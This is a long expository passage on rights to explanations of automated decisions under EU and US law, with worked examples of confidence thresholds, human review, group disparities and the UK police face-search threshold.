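The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check these details, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the law required.

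In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, because she cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The company must give a concise, easily accessible and intelligible explanation even if the calculation is complicated.

The words "actually applied" mean that Dun & Bradstreet has to explain why the real assessment differed from the favourable result it reported to CK. If it withheld the real credit profile, she is entitled to that as well.

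Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard on its own, because most people could not use them to understand the decision. The CJEU therefore did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. This helps people who would have received a formula they could not follow, but it disadvantages anyone with a technical adviser. An adviser who has the formula and CK's values can recalculate her score and find a mistake that a plain summary may not reveal. The ruling still allows a company to provide both the formula and a plain summary.

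The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result. The company can work this out by rerunning the model with one input altered, without revealing the weights.

### How courts and authorities weigh trade secrets

If a company believes that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the ruling requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, but the person must receive some information. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh each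 case individually.

An authority could reach different decisions about different items on the Vienna expert's list. There is little reason to keep CK's own data from her. The authority could keep the formula confidential but run it on her data and tell her whether it gives the reported score. It could also examine other people's scores without showing them to her.

The authority would need staff able to carry out these checks. Vienna's enforcement office had accepted an explanation that contradicted the actual assessment.

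The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to have a simple explanation ready, in the hope that they will not need to disclose technical details. This is sensible if the explanation is accurate, but a simple explanation can be inaccurate, as "equal weighting" was.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an institution bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

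Article 86 places the duty on the institution that uses the system, and the decision does not have to be solely automated. A bank employee's decision based partly on a high-risk system's score could therefore come under Article 86 even if it fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027, when the duties for listed high-risk systems now start. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system.

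The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, not yet in force, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One concerns the exception for contracts. At present, a person can argue that an automated decision was unnecessary because an equally effective human alternative was available. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, that argument would no longer be enough by itself. The city in the deposit loan example could then defend its automatic refusals more easily, even if its staff could decide every application.

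The campaign group EDRi (2026) warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. It also objects to a proposal that would let organisations refuse some requests for access to personal data, for instance because the person has a purpose other than data protection. An applicant who wants evidence for a lawsuit could be refused on that ground.

Member states have since revised the text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed that an early compromise appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. But a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, appears to keep the point about human alternatives in its explanatory text. On access requests, that draft puts more weight on whether the organisation can show abusive intent, such as an offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

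The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The summary in Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) mentions simpler handling of unfounded or excessive requests but not Article 22. When the law firm published the recap on 24 November, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so negotiations could not begin.

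### A specimen explanation

Suppose the city's deposit-loan scheme has two cut-points. It refuses applications below 0.50, approves those at 0.80 or above, and has staff decide the rest. The supplier's model calculates the chance of repayment on time as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.2 + 0.2 × j − 0.5 × m))).

Here j is the number of years the applicant has been in the same job, up to five, and m is the number of missed bills in the past two years. Ms Berger has one year in her job and three missed bills, so her total is 1.2 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.1 and her score is 0.475. The city could write to her as follows:

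> We refused your application for a deposit loan of 1,200 euros on 3 March 2026. A computer program made this decision without any member of staff looking at your application. The program estimated that you had a 47.5 per cent chance of repaying on time. We refuse applications below 50 per cent and approve those at 80 per cent or above. Staff decide the rest. The program used two facts about you. You have been in your job for one year, and the credit register lists three missed bills: electricity in May 2024, and telephone in January and February 2025. A longer time in the same job raises the estimate, up to five years, and each missed bill lowers it. With two missed bills instead of three, your estimate would have been 60 per cent, and a member of staff would have decided. Staff would also have decided if you had been in your job for two years. With no missed bills, we would have approved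 the loan. We tested the program in 2024 on loans that staff had approved without seeing its estimates. Of 200 borrowers with estimates between 45 and 50 per cent, 96 repaid on time. If a fact is wrong, or you want us to consider something else, you can reply to Ms Novak, who will review your case and can reverse the decision. You can also ask us for a copy of your data or complain to the data protection authority.

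The letter compares well with the EU standard:

| The ruling's test | Ms Berger's letter |
|---|---|
| Which personal data did the program use? | Her time in the job and three dated bills |
| How did it use them? | The direction of each effect, her estimate and both cut-points |
| Can she understand the explanation? | Plain language and no formula |
| What would have changed the result? | One fewer missed bill or one more year in the job for a staff decision, and no missed bills for approval |
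| Can she contest the decision? | Yes, with a named person who can reverse it |

The city has to check whether the explanation describes the procedure "actually applied", because a letter written from a general description of the model could be clear but wrong. It should run the archived version of the model on her data and confirm that it gives 0.475, then do the same for each changed case.

The changes the city lists should include facts that the person may be able to dispute. The city could have mentioned only the second year in the job, which would be true but would not help Ms Berger much. But a missed bill may be an error in the register, and correcting it would get her application to a member of staff. The city should not present the changes as advice for a later application, because the model or the cut-points may have changed by then.

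The CJEU did not say whether an institution has to disclose its threshold. Ms Berger's score leads to a refusal only because the threshold is set at 0.50, so the threshold is arguably part of the procedure. A city that wanted to keep it secret, as British police have done with a face-search threshold, would have to give its reasons to the authority or a court.

The ruling does not require the repayment figures. Without them, though, Ms Berger would know how the program calculated 47.5 per cent but would have no evidence that the number was calibrated. However good the letter is, the refusal is lawful only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

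### Reasons, checks and source code in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can request them. Under the regulation, it is not sufficient to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender must name the factors but does not have to explain how they affected the result, so "length of employment" can be enough.

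The official commentary on Regulation B offers two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who passed, or only just passed, the minimum score, or with the average for all applicants. More exactly, the first comparison uses people whose total was at or slightly above the minimum. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. With invented averages, the two comparisons give Ms Berger different answers:

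| Factor | Her points | Average just above the 0.50 cut-point | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Missed bills | −1.50 | −1.65 | −0.30 |

She falls short only on time in her job when compared with people who narrowly avoided refusal, but her largest shortfall compared with all applicants is on missed bills. Her notice could therefore give either as the first reason. In both cases, she would not learn from the notice that her application would have gone to a member of staff if she had missed one fewer bill.

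Teachers in Houston needed to check their scores, which reasons alone would not have let them do. Their school district used EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS, to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, and the district did not verify the scores. The district also told teachers that correcting one score would require paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores.

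In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed teachers to go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them fair procedures, because they had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were correct. The US Constitution requires fair procedures before a public employer takes away a protected job. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedures, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it. He rejected a separate claim that the system was too inaccurate for the district to use. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not verify.

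A criminal defendant can sometimes go further and have experts read the code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in a New Jersey murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its developer argued that the source code was a trade secret and that reading its roughly 170,000 lines would take one person more than eight years. The appeals court gave the defence access to the code and its development documents under a protective order. It noted that independent reviewers had found faults in other DNA programs by reading their code.

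The New Jersey court did not give every defendant automatic access. A judge has to consider whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert, and how specific it is. The judge also considers what safeguards could protect the developer, and anything else particular to the case. The different routes give different people access to different things:

| Route | Who may see what | Conditions |
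|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The person sees the data used and an intelligible account of how. An authority or court sees disputed secrets. | An automated decision has a significant effect. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person sees the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | The system is on the high-risk list, and the effect is significant and adverse. |
| Regulation B | The applicant sees the principal reasons. | A lender refuses credit or takes certain other adverse action. |
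| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The consumer sees the credit score used, its range and key factors, and can get a free copy of the credit report. | A lender relied on a credit report and its score. |
| Houston ruling | The employee must have a meaningful way to check the score, but has no automatic right to the code. | A public employer threatens a constitutionally protected job. |
| *Pickett* | Defence experts see source code and development documents. | The defence shows a particular need, and a protective order limits use. |

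### Cases that go to human review

A low-confidence result that only sends a case to a person will usually not trigger Article 22. If Ms Berger had scored 0.60, the program would only have sent her application to a member of staff. If that person had considered it properly and made the decision, she would not have had the right CK won to an explanation. She could still have used the general right of access to ask for her personal data, including the score.

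A referral can itself cause harm, though. If staff take three weeks to reach an application that the program could have approved in a minute, the applicant may lose the flat. She could argue that the referral was an automated decision with a significant effect. Neither CJEU ruling settles this, and a short delay is much less likely to qualify than stopping benefit payments until someone completes the review.

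The human review must also be meaningful. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard those drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

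An agency can use calibrated scores to check whether its reviewers do more than confirm the machine's answers. Suppose it refers 1,000 benefit claims to reviewers, and the provisional answers have calibrated scores that average 0.65. About 350 of them should be wrong. If the reviewers change only 20, they are probably following the machine, and a court could conclude that they draw strongly on its output. The agency can test this by giving a sample of the same claims to other reviewers without showing them the provisional answers.

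## Handling the cases below the threshold and changes over time

An agency has four main options when a prediction scores below the threshold. It can have a reviewer decide the case without seeing the prediction, show the reviewer the prediction, ask for more information, or take no action.

### Options for a low-scoring prediction

A reviewer who does not see the prediction makes an independent decision, but this kind of review usually takes the most staff time. If an agency refers 2,500 cases a month to staff who can handle 2,000, it will have 3,000 cases waiting after six months, and a new case will wait about six weeks. That delay may not matter for annual statistics, but it does matter to a loan applicant.

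Showing reviewers the machine's prediction can save time, but they may accept it without checking. Suppose reviewers working alone are right 80 per cent of the time on referred cases and the machine is right 60 per cent of the time. If reviewers copy the machine on a random half of the cases and judge the rest as before, they will be right 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70 per cent of the time. Copying would help if the machine were more accurate than the reviewers, but referred cases are the ones on which it is least reliable.

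In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare withholding uncertain predictions from reviewers with showing them under a yellow flag, a warning that might make reviewers more careful. They cite research in which people often followed wrong recommendations, and in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. They argue that the flag is legally safer in the United Kingdom, partly because the reviewer still has the prediction to work with. Their analysis is legal, and they say it is uncertain whether flags improve decisions in practice. They also question whether unaided judgement is better in their two examples, credit and reoffending, because reviewers cannot foresee the outcome any better than the model can.

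Another possibility is to let reviewers choose an answer first and then show them the machine's. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021) describes a Bureau of Labor Statistics plan to test this with online workers, who would assign job titles to 24 fictional injury reports. Some workers would see suggested codes before choosing, some would see them afterwards and could change their answer, and a control group would see none. The Bureau also planned to vary whether workers saw probabilities. In half the cases, it would attach high probabilities to implausible codes, which would show how far people follow a number against their own judgement. The note reports no results. An agency could run the same comparison with its own reviewers on labelled cases.

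Asking for more information works when somebody knows the missing fact. The employer of a "firefighter/paramedic" may know which job the worker spends more time on. According to Kaplan, the Bureau's coders often have to call employers back because reports lack detail, which takes up time on both sides. The agency also has to decide what to do if nobody answers. If it drops those cases or treats silence as a reason for refusal, the result will depend on who is easy to reach.

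Taking no action on predictions below the threshold takes the least work, but for a warning it has the same effect as predicting "no". Suppose an agency investigates only payments with a fraud score of 0.90 or more. If 1,000 payments fall below that threshold and their calibrated fraud probabilities average 0.30, the agency will ignore about 300 fraudulent payments. It could instead rank the 1,000 by score and check as many as staff have time for. In official statistics, discarding uncertain codes can distort the results. If "firefighter/paramedic" always scores low, injuries to people with that job title will be missing from the figures.

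### Reviewers' errors

Reviewers can also be wrong. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) lists inconsistent coding between regions among the reasons the Bureau of Labor Statistics started using computers. Even the Bureau's experts agreed with each other only about 70 per cent of the time.

If every report has one right code, at least one expert is wrong whenever two disagree, so this figure sets a minimum for the experts' error rate. If they disagree on 30 of 100 reports, at least 30 of their 200 codes are wrong, or 15 per cent. The true rate is higher if both experts sometimes choose the same wrong code. But some reports may have no single right code, so part of the disagreement may come from the classification.

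Suppose an agency accepts 8,000 of 10,000 automated predictions and sends the other 2,000 cases to reviewers. The accepted predictions are wrong 4 per cent of the time, and the reviewers are wrong 15 per cent of the time. The final data then contain 320 errors from the machine and 300 from the reviewers, so almost half of the errors come from the fifth of cases that people decided.

The agency could have two people review each referred case and a third settle disagreements. If the first two disagree on 30 per cent of cases, 2,000 cases need 4,600 reviews instead of 2,000. The third reviewer still won't see the cases in which the first two made the same mistake. Double review may be worth the extra work for decisions that could seriously harm someone. For routine coding, the agency can double-review a sample to measure how reliable its reviewers are.

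### Referral and error rates by group

A single threshold can produce much higher referral rates for some groups than for others, even if the scores are calibrated for every group. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 cases each, with a threshold of 0.90.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases scored 0.95 | 800 | 400 |
| Cases scored 0.70 | 200 | 600 |
| Referral rate | 20% | 60% |
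| Accepted-case error rate if scores are calibrated | 5% | 5% |
| Accepted-case error rate if B's scores of 0.95 are right 85% of the time | 5% | 15% |

To reduce group B's referral rate to 20 per cent, the agency would have to accept 400 of the group's cases scored 0.70. Even with calibrated scores, this would raise the error rate among group B's accepted cases from 5 to 17.5 per cent. It may be better to improve the model's predictions for group B or to review the group's cases faster. In the last row, the combined error rate is 8.3 per cent, which does not show that group B's rate is three times group A's.

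Sargeant and colleagues explain that lenders often have less data, or less reliable data, about groups they have historically excluded, so applicants from those groups are more likely to get uncertain predictions. These applicants then wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can count as a disadvantage under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

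#### The 2020 study of accuracy gaps

Raising the threshold can also widen differences in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five public datasets: photographs of people, photographs of birds, chest X-rays, online comments and pairs of sentences. They chose datasets in which models were known to learn misleading shortcuts. For example, patients with fluid around a lung are often treated with a chest tube, so a model may learn to rely on the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients.

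The researchers grouped cases by the combination of right answer and shortcut feature. One group, for example, was patients who had fluid but no tube or other device. They did not give the models the group labels. They then raised the threshold and measured accuracy on the accepted cases in each group.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy at the start often gained little. On the sentence pairs, accepting only the most confident half of the predictions raised that group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, while the next-lowest group's rose from 77 to 95, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the photographs of people, which the model sorted by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

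Accuracy can fall in this way if a model is more confident when it is wrong. Suppose it gets 40 of a group's 100 cases right, 10 of them with high confidence, and 60 wrong, 30 of them with high confidence. Accepting only the high-confidence predictions lowers accuracy from 40 per cent to 25 per cent (10 of 40). Jones and colleagues proved a related result for a broad class of symmetrical distributions of confidence, where confidence counts as negative when the prediction is wrong. For these distributions, raising the threshold improves accuracy if the model is right at least half the time before any threshold is applied, and otherwise reduces it.

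They also compared each model with an imaginary system that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picked them without regard to group. The real models did worse than the imaginary system for the worst group. The problem largely went away when the researchers used a training method that reduces the worst group's error, because this made accuracy more equal across groups before they applied any threshold. That method requires group labels for the training cases, which an agency may not have. The researchers picked datasets with known shortcuts, so their results show that the problem can be serious, but not how common it is.

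#### Later findings

Later studies have looked at how often systems refer each group. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that match images to text. They compared two confidence scores: the model's total for its best answer, and the margin between its best and second-best totals. They set thresholds to accept about 80 per cent of images and measured how far the acceptance rate for the least-accepted group fell below the overall rate.

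On photographs of birds against land or water, this gap was 13 to 22 percentage points with the margin and 4 to 6 with the best total, but the best total raised the overall error rate among accepted cases by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset of objects in different settings, the best total narrowed the gap for only two of the three models and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. An agency therefore has to compare scores on its own cases. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to a score evens out referral rates but makes the score worse at finding errors, so equal referral rates alone do not show that a score is good.

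Referral rates can be similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will do on school exercises, with about 20 per cent of predictions referred. The rate was between 19 and 22 per cent for every gender group. It varied more with age, at 15–18 per cent in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29 per cent in years 9 to 11. The paper does not treat this as unfair, because it found no sign that any year group was referred more than the difficulty of its cases would explain.

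Such checks can still miss smaller groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually compare only broad groups, so a system could refer men and women equally often but refer older women far more than anyone else. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to refer people it would rather not serve, and recommends documenting what happens to referred cases. For a lender, this would include waiting times and final decisions for each group.

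### New kinds of case

A new kind of case can still score high if it resembles one the model already knows.

Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, tested this with a small neural network that labels network traffic as normal or as one of several types of attack. He trained the network without one attack type, then tested it on that type. He did this for nine attack types in one public dataset and seven in another. The table shows the average share of unseen attacks that fell below each of two thresholds and would have been referred.

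| Threshold | UNSW-NB15 dataset | CIC-IDS2017 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 37.5% | almost none |
| 0.99 | 97.3% | 17.8% |

A threshold of 0.99 caught nearly all unseen attacks in the first dataset but missed most of them in the second, where the network's highest-scoring label for an unseen attack was "normal" 94.5 per cent of the time on average. For five of the seven attack types, at least half of the attacks had confidence scores of 0.999 or more.

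Even the 17.8 per cent average may be too favourable, because it gives every attack type equal weight although one type had a single test case and another had five. If the network referred that single case, that case alone added 14.3 percentage points to the average.

A calibration check on familiar attacks would not have revealed the problem. When all the attack types were in the training data, the network's calibration error on the second dataset was 0.001 or less. On traffic from later days that included an attack type missing from the training data, it was about 0.40. The network receives only summary statistics for each connection, and in those statistics a port scan, in which an attacker looks for a way into a computer, can look just like harmless traffic, in which case no threshold can separate the two.

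Santillana also added labelled examples of the missing types and retrained the network. At a threshold of 0.50, referrals of those types in the first dataset rose from 37.5 to 87.9 per cent. In the second they stayed at zero, but a separate output that estimates whether traffic is an attack of any kind became better at ranking those attacks above normal traffic, with its average AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.97. Both datasets are public and have known labelling errors, some of which Santillana corrected. The percentages may therefore not apply to a working network, but they show that a threshold can work well on one set of new cases and fail on another.

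#### Missing data and changed conditions

Doku distinguishes uncertainty due to a lack of data from uncertainty due to changed conditions. His film-rating experiments tested both, using a confidence score based on the number of past ratings. For viewers the model had never seen, refusing the least certain quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. For later ratings, when viewers' tastes may have changed, refusing the least certain tenth reduced it from 1.027 to 1.021, but refusing a quarter raised it to 1.035.

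Resetting the threshold using recent ratings did not help. With 15 per cent of predictions refused, the average error was 1.032 with regularly updated thresholds and 1.028 with the original ones. The score ranked the cases wrongly, and moving the threshold does not change the ranking. Disagreement between models worked better as a score. Doku trained five models from different random starting points and refused the predictions on which they disagreed most. Refusing a quarter of predictions this way reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

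These differences are small, and Doku acknowledges that his evidence about changed conditions comes mainly from this one dataset. He recommends sorting labelled cases into bands by score and checking that accuracy rises from each band to the next. Records of 10,000 hospital stays passed this check, with accuracy rising from 23 per cent in the lowest of five bands to 94 per cent in the highest. But a threshold of 0.8 accepted only 3 per cent of the stays. The check also cannot detect a problem with a new kind of case unless the labelled cases include examples of it.

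### The COVID-19 exception

In 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used the keywords "covid" and "corona", rather than low confidence scores, to select COVID-19 reports for staff to code.

Errors in these reports could have badly distorted the statistics. According to BLS, the rate of respiratory illness rose from 1.1 cases per 10,000 full-time workers in 2019 to 44.0 in 2020, and these cases accounted for nearly all of the increase in workplace illness. The official classification had no separate code for COVID-19, so BLS put the cases under "Other diseases due to viruses, not elsewhere classified". A model trained on earlier reports had no examples of COVID-19 under that code. It might have given some COVID-19 reports low scores, but Santillana's results show why BLS could not rely on that.

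The keyword rule required staff to code a large number of extra reports, and it would have missed a report in which the employer wrote only that a nurse "tested positive after treating a patient." It also depended on someone knowing about the new illness and how employers would describe it. The Bureau needed the rule only until it had retrained the model on COVID-19 cases.

Other agencies can use the same approach when they know something has changed. If a new benefit or a new type of job appears, they can refer every case that mentions it until they have enough labelled examples to retrain and test the model.

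### Monitoring both sides of the threshold

An agency that checks only referred cases cannot see errors among the cases it accepts. In the invented example below, a new kind of case appears between January and June. In June the agency accepts the model's predictions for 600 of these cases, and 540 are wrong. The error rate on the other accepted cases stays at 4 per cent.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
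| Referred | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Referred predictions that reviewers correct | 800 | 800 |
| Accepted | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong among accepted | 320 | 836 |
| Accepted-case error rate | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Expected errors in a random sample of 200 accepted cases | 8 | 21 |

The reviewers' records are the same in both months, and coverage is 80 per cent in each. Only the sample of accepted cases shows that the error rate has more than doubled.

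A monthly routine could have four steps:

1. Draw one random sample from the accepted cases and another from the referred cases.
2. Have experts label both samples without seeing the machine's prediction or the reviewer's decision.
3. Calculate coverage, the accepted-case error rate and the reviewers' error rate separately, for all cases and for each important group.
4. Investigate any change too large to be chance, starting with the wrong predictions that scored highest.

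The agency can mix the accepted cases into the reviewers' normal queue, so that reviewers don't treat them as less important. It should not use complaints in place of a random sample, because people rarely complain about errors in their favour and may never find out about an error in a statistical code.

The agency needs to track coverage and the accepted-case error rate separately because they can change independently. If coverage falls while the error rate stays the same, the cases have probably become harder, and the agency needs more reviewers. If coverage rises after a software update, the new version may be more accurate or may only report higher scores, and the error rate will show which. If errors rise while coverage stays the same, as in the table, the model is giving high scores to wrong predictions, and the agency may need a rule that sends the affected kind of case to reviewers.

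With 200 accepted cases a month, the agency will usually notice a rise in the error rate from 4 to 10.5 per cent, but a rise from 4 to 5 per cent adds only two errors a month on average, so the agency has to combine several months to detect it. Results for small groups are even less certain. Sahoo and colleagues do not report an error rate for a group with fewer than 25 accepted cases, and even 25 cases without an error are consistent with a true error rate of 11 per cent.

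A random sample can miss rare new cases. If 20 of the 8,000 accepted cases are of a new kind, a sample of 200 has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. The agency can also search for words that have suddenly become common, watch for growth in the use of "not elsewhere classified" codes and ask reviewers to report anything unfamiliar.

An agency should repeat the full test of the threshold whenever the model, the recalibration, the code list or the population changes. For survey year 2023, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to move its autocoder to a new edition of the injury classification, which meant converting its training data. After such a change, the agency can keep the old version running or send more cases to reviewers until it has labelled enough newly accepted cases.

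## A worked case: the face-search threshold of British police

British police can search for an unknown suspect's face in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million images of people detained at police stations. The photographs of suspects come from CCTV, phones, doorbell cameras and social media. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. Software from the company Cognitec gives each comparison a similarity score, which measures how alike two faces are, and lists the highest-scoring images as candidates.

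The software shows a trained operator only the candidates that score at or above a threshold. If the right person's image scores just below it, nobody reviews that image. This is not an acceptance threshold, because the police are supposed to review every candidate the software returns.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches of a gallery of about 180,000 images, using photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets. In 3,513 searches, the gallery contained another photograph of the same person. In 3,914 it did not, so any candidate the software returned was wrong.

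With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns candidates for people not in the gallery. The testers therefore measured two rates at each threshold. The true positive rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that returned the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that returned anyone.

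Neither rate is the chance that a returned list contains the right person. That also depends on g, the share of searched people who are in the gallery:

chance = g × true positive rate / (g × true positive rate + (1 − g) × false positive rate)

If g is 30 per cent, the chance at a threshold of 0.80 is 0.30 × 0.990 / (0.30 × 0.990 + 0.70 × 0.027), or 94 per cent. The table gives the measured rates and what they would mean for 1,000 searches.

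| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Lists with the right person | Lists without | Chance that a list contains the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 276 | 0 | almost 100% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 292 | 1 | over 99% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 297 | 19 | 94% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 299 | 92 | 76% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 299 | 228 | 57% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 adds two correct lists and 209 wrong ones. At 25,000 searches a month, the police would get about 470 wrong lists at 0.80 and 5,700 at 0.70.

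The chance falls if fewer of the searched people are in the gallery. With g at 10 per cent, it is 80 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 and 25 per cent at 0.70. This is the chance that the right person is anywhere on the list, and a list of five candidates that includes the right person also includes four other people.

### Differences between groups

False positive rates differed widely by sex and ethnic group. The next table again assumes that 30 per cent of the people searched for are in the gallery, with the same share in every group.

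| | False positive rate at 0.80 | Chance that a list is right at 0.80 | False positive rate at 0.70 | Chance that a list is right at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 81% | 71.6% | 37% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 89% | 38.6% | 53% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 93% | 48.0% | 47% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| White women | 0.1% | over 99% | 14.9% | 74% |
| White men | 0.0% | almost 100% | 8.4% | 84% |

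An officer who sees a score of 0.80 cannot tell from the number that a list is less reliable when the photograph shows a Black woman.

The gap between Black and white women is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The test included 60 Black women, and their false match rate of 9.9 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The white women's rate of 0.1 per cent probably represents a single false match in about 800 searches, so the ratio of 99 to 1 could easily have been much larger or smaller.

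A false match affects someone in the gallery, not the person in the photograph. The testers reweighted the searches to match the sex and ethnicity of people arrested in England and Wales, to see who would be listed by mistake. Black women made up about 1 per cent of the people searched for, but 9 per cent of the top candidates wrongly returned at a threshold of 0.70. With this mix, the overall false positive rate fell to 13 per cent, which would raise the chance that a list is right from 57 to about 77 per cent.

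Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false positives but made differences in how often the software found people of each ethnic group more visible. It found 97.9 per cent of Asian people who were in the gallery, 91.3 per cent of white people and 86.9 per cent of Black people. In this test, 0.85 looks like a better compromise. At that threshold, the software missed 2.6 per cent of the people in the gallery, and the remaining differences in false positives were not statistically significant.

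### How real searches differ from the test

The photographs in the test were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A CCTV frame may be blurred, dark or taken from above. The National Physical Laboratory notes that image quality can change the scores, so the police may need a different threshold for poor photographs. If blurring lowers the score of a true match from 0.92 to 0.78, a search with a threshold of 0.80 will miss the right person. Images in police galleries can also be poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* reports a review that found a "sizeable portion" of the images collected in Scotland between 2019 and 2024 unusable for facial recognition.

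The real gallery is also about 105 times the size of the test gallery, and every extra image is another chance to find a lookalike. If all images had the same independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of p in the test would become

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁵.

A rate of 2.7 per cent would rise to 94 per cent, and the chance that a list at a threshold of 0.80 contains the right person would fall from 94 to 31 per cent. The formula probably overstates the increase in the rate, because some faces produce many false matches and others hardly any. But the test's 94 per cent chance that a list contains the right person is very likely too high for real searches.

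The gap in false positive rates between groups may be smaller in practice. The test gallery had about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnic group, and most false matches are between people of the same group. If the real database has the same proportions as arrests from 2020 to 2022, it has about six times as many images of Black women as the test gallery and over eighty times as many of white women. Both groups' rates would rise, but white women's would rise by a larger factor.

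### The higher threshold of 2024

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was biased. A National Physical Laboratory review had found that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered the threshold raised enough to reduce the bias significantly.

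The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of limited benefit, and the Council reversed the change the following month.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later examined the same events and gave a slightly different timetable. In its account, as reported in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the Council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month.

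The fall from 56 to 14 per cent does not reveal how many correct leads the police lost, because it counts right and wrong lists together. These two invented possibilities both fit the figures for 100 searches:

| | Lists at the lower threshold | Lists at the higher threshold | Correct leads lost | Wrong lists avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lists were wrong | 15 right, 41 wrong | 13 right, 1 wrong | 2 | 40 |
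| Most lists were right | 40 right, 16 wrong | 14 right, 0 wrong | 26 | 16 |

The higher threshold was a great improvement in the first case, but the forces had good reason to complain in the second. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8 per cent of true matches, which might suggest the first case. But the test used good photographs, and the same change could remove many more true matches from searches with poor CCTV images.

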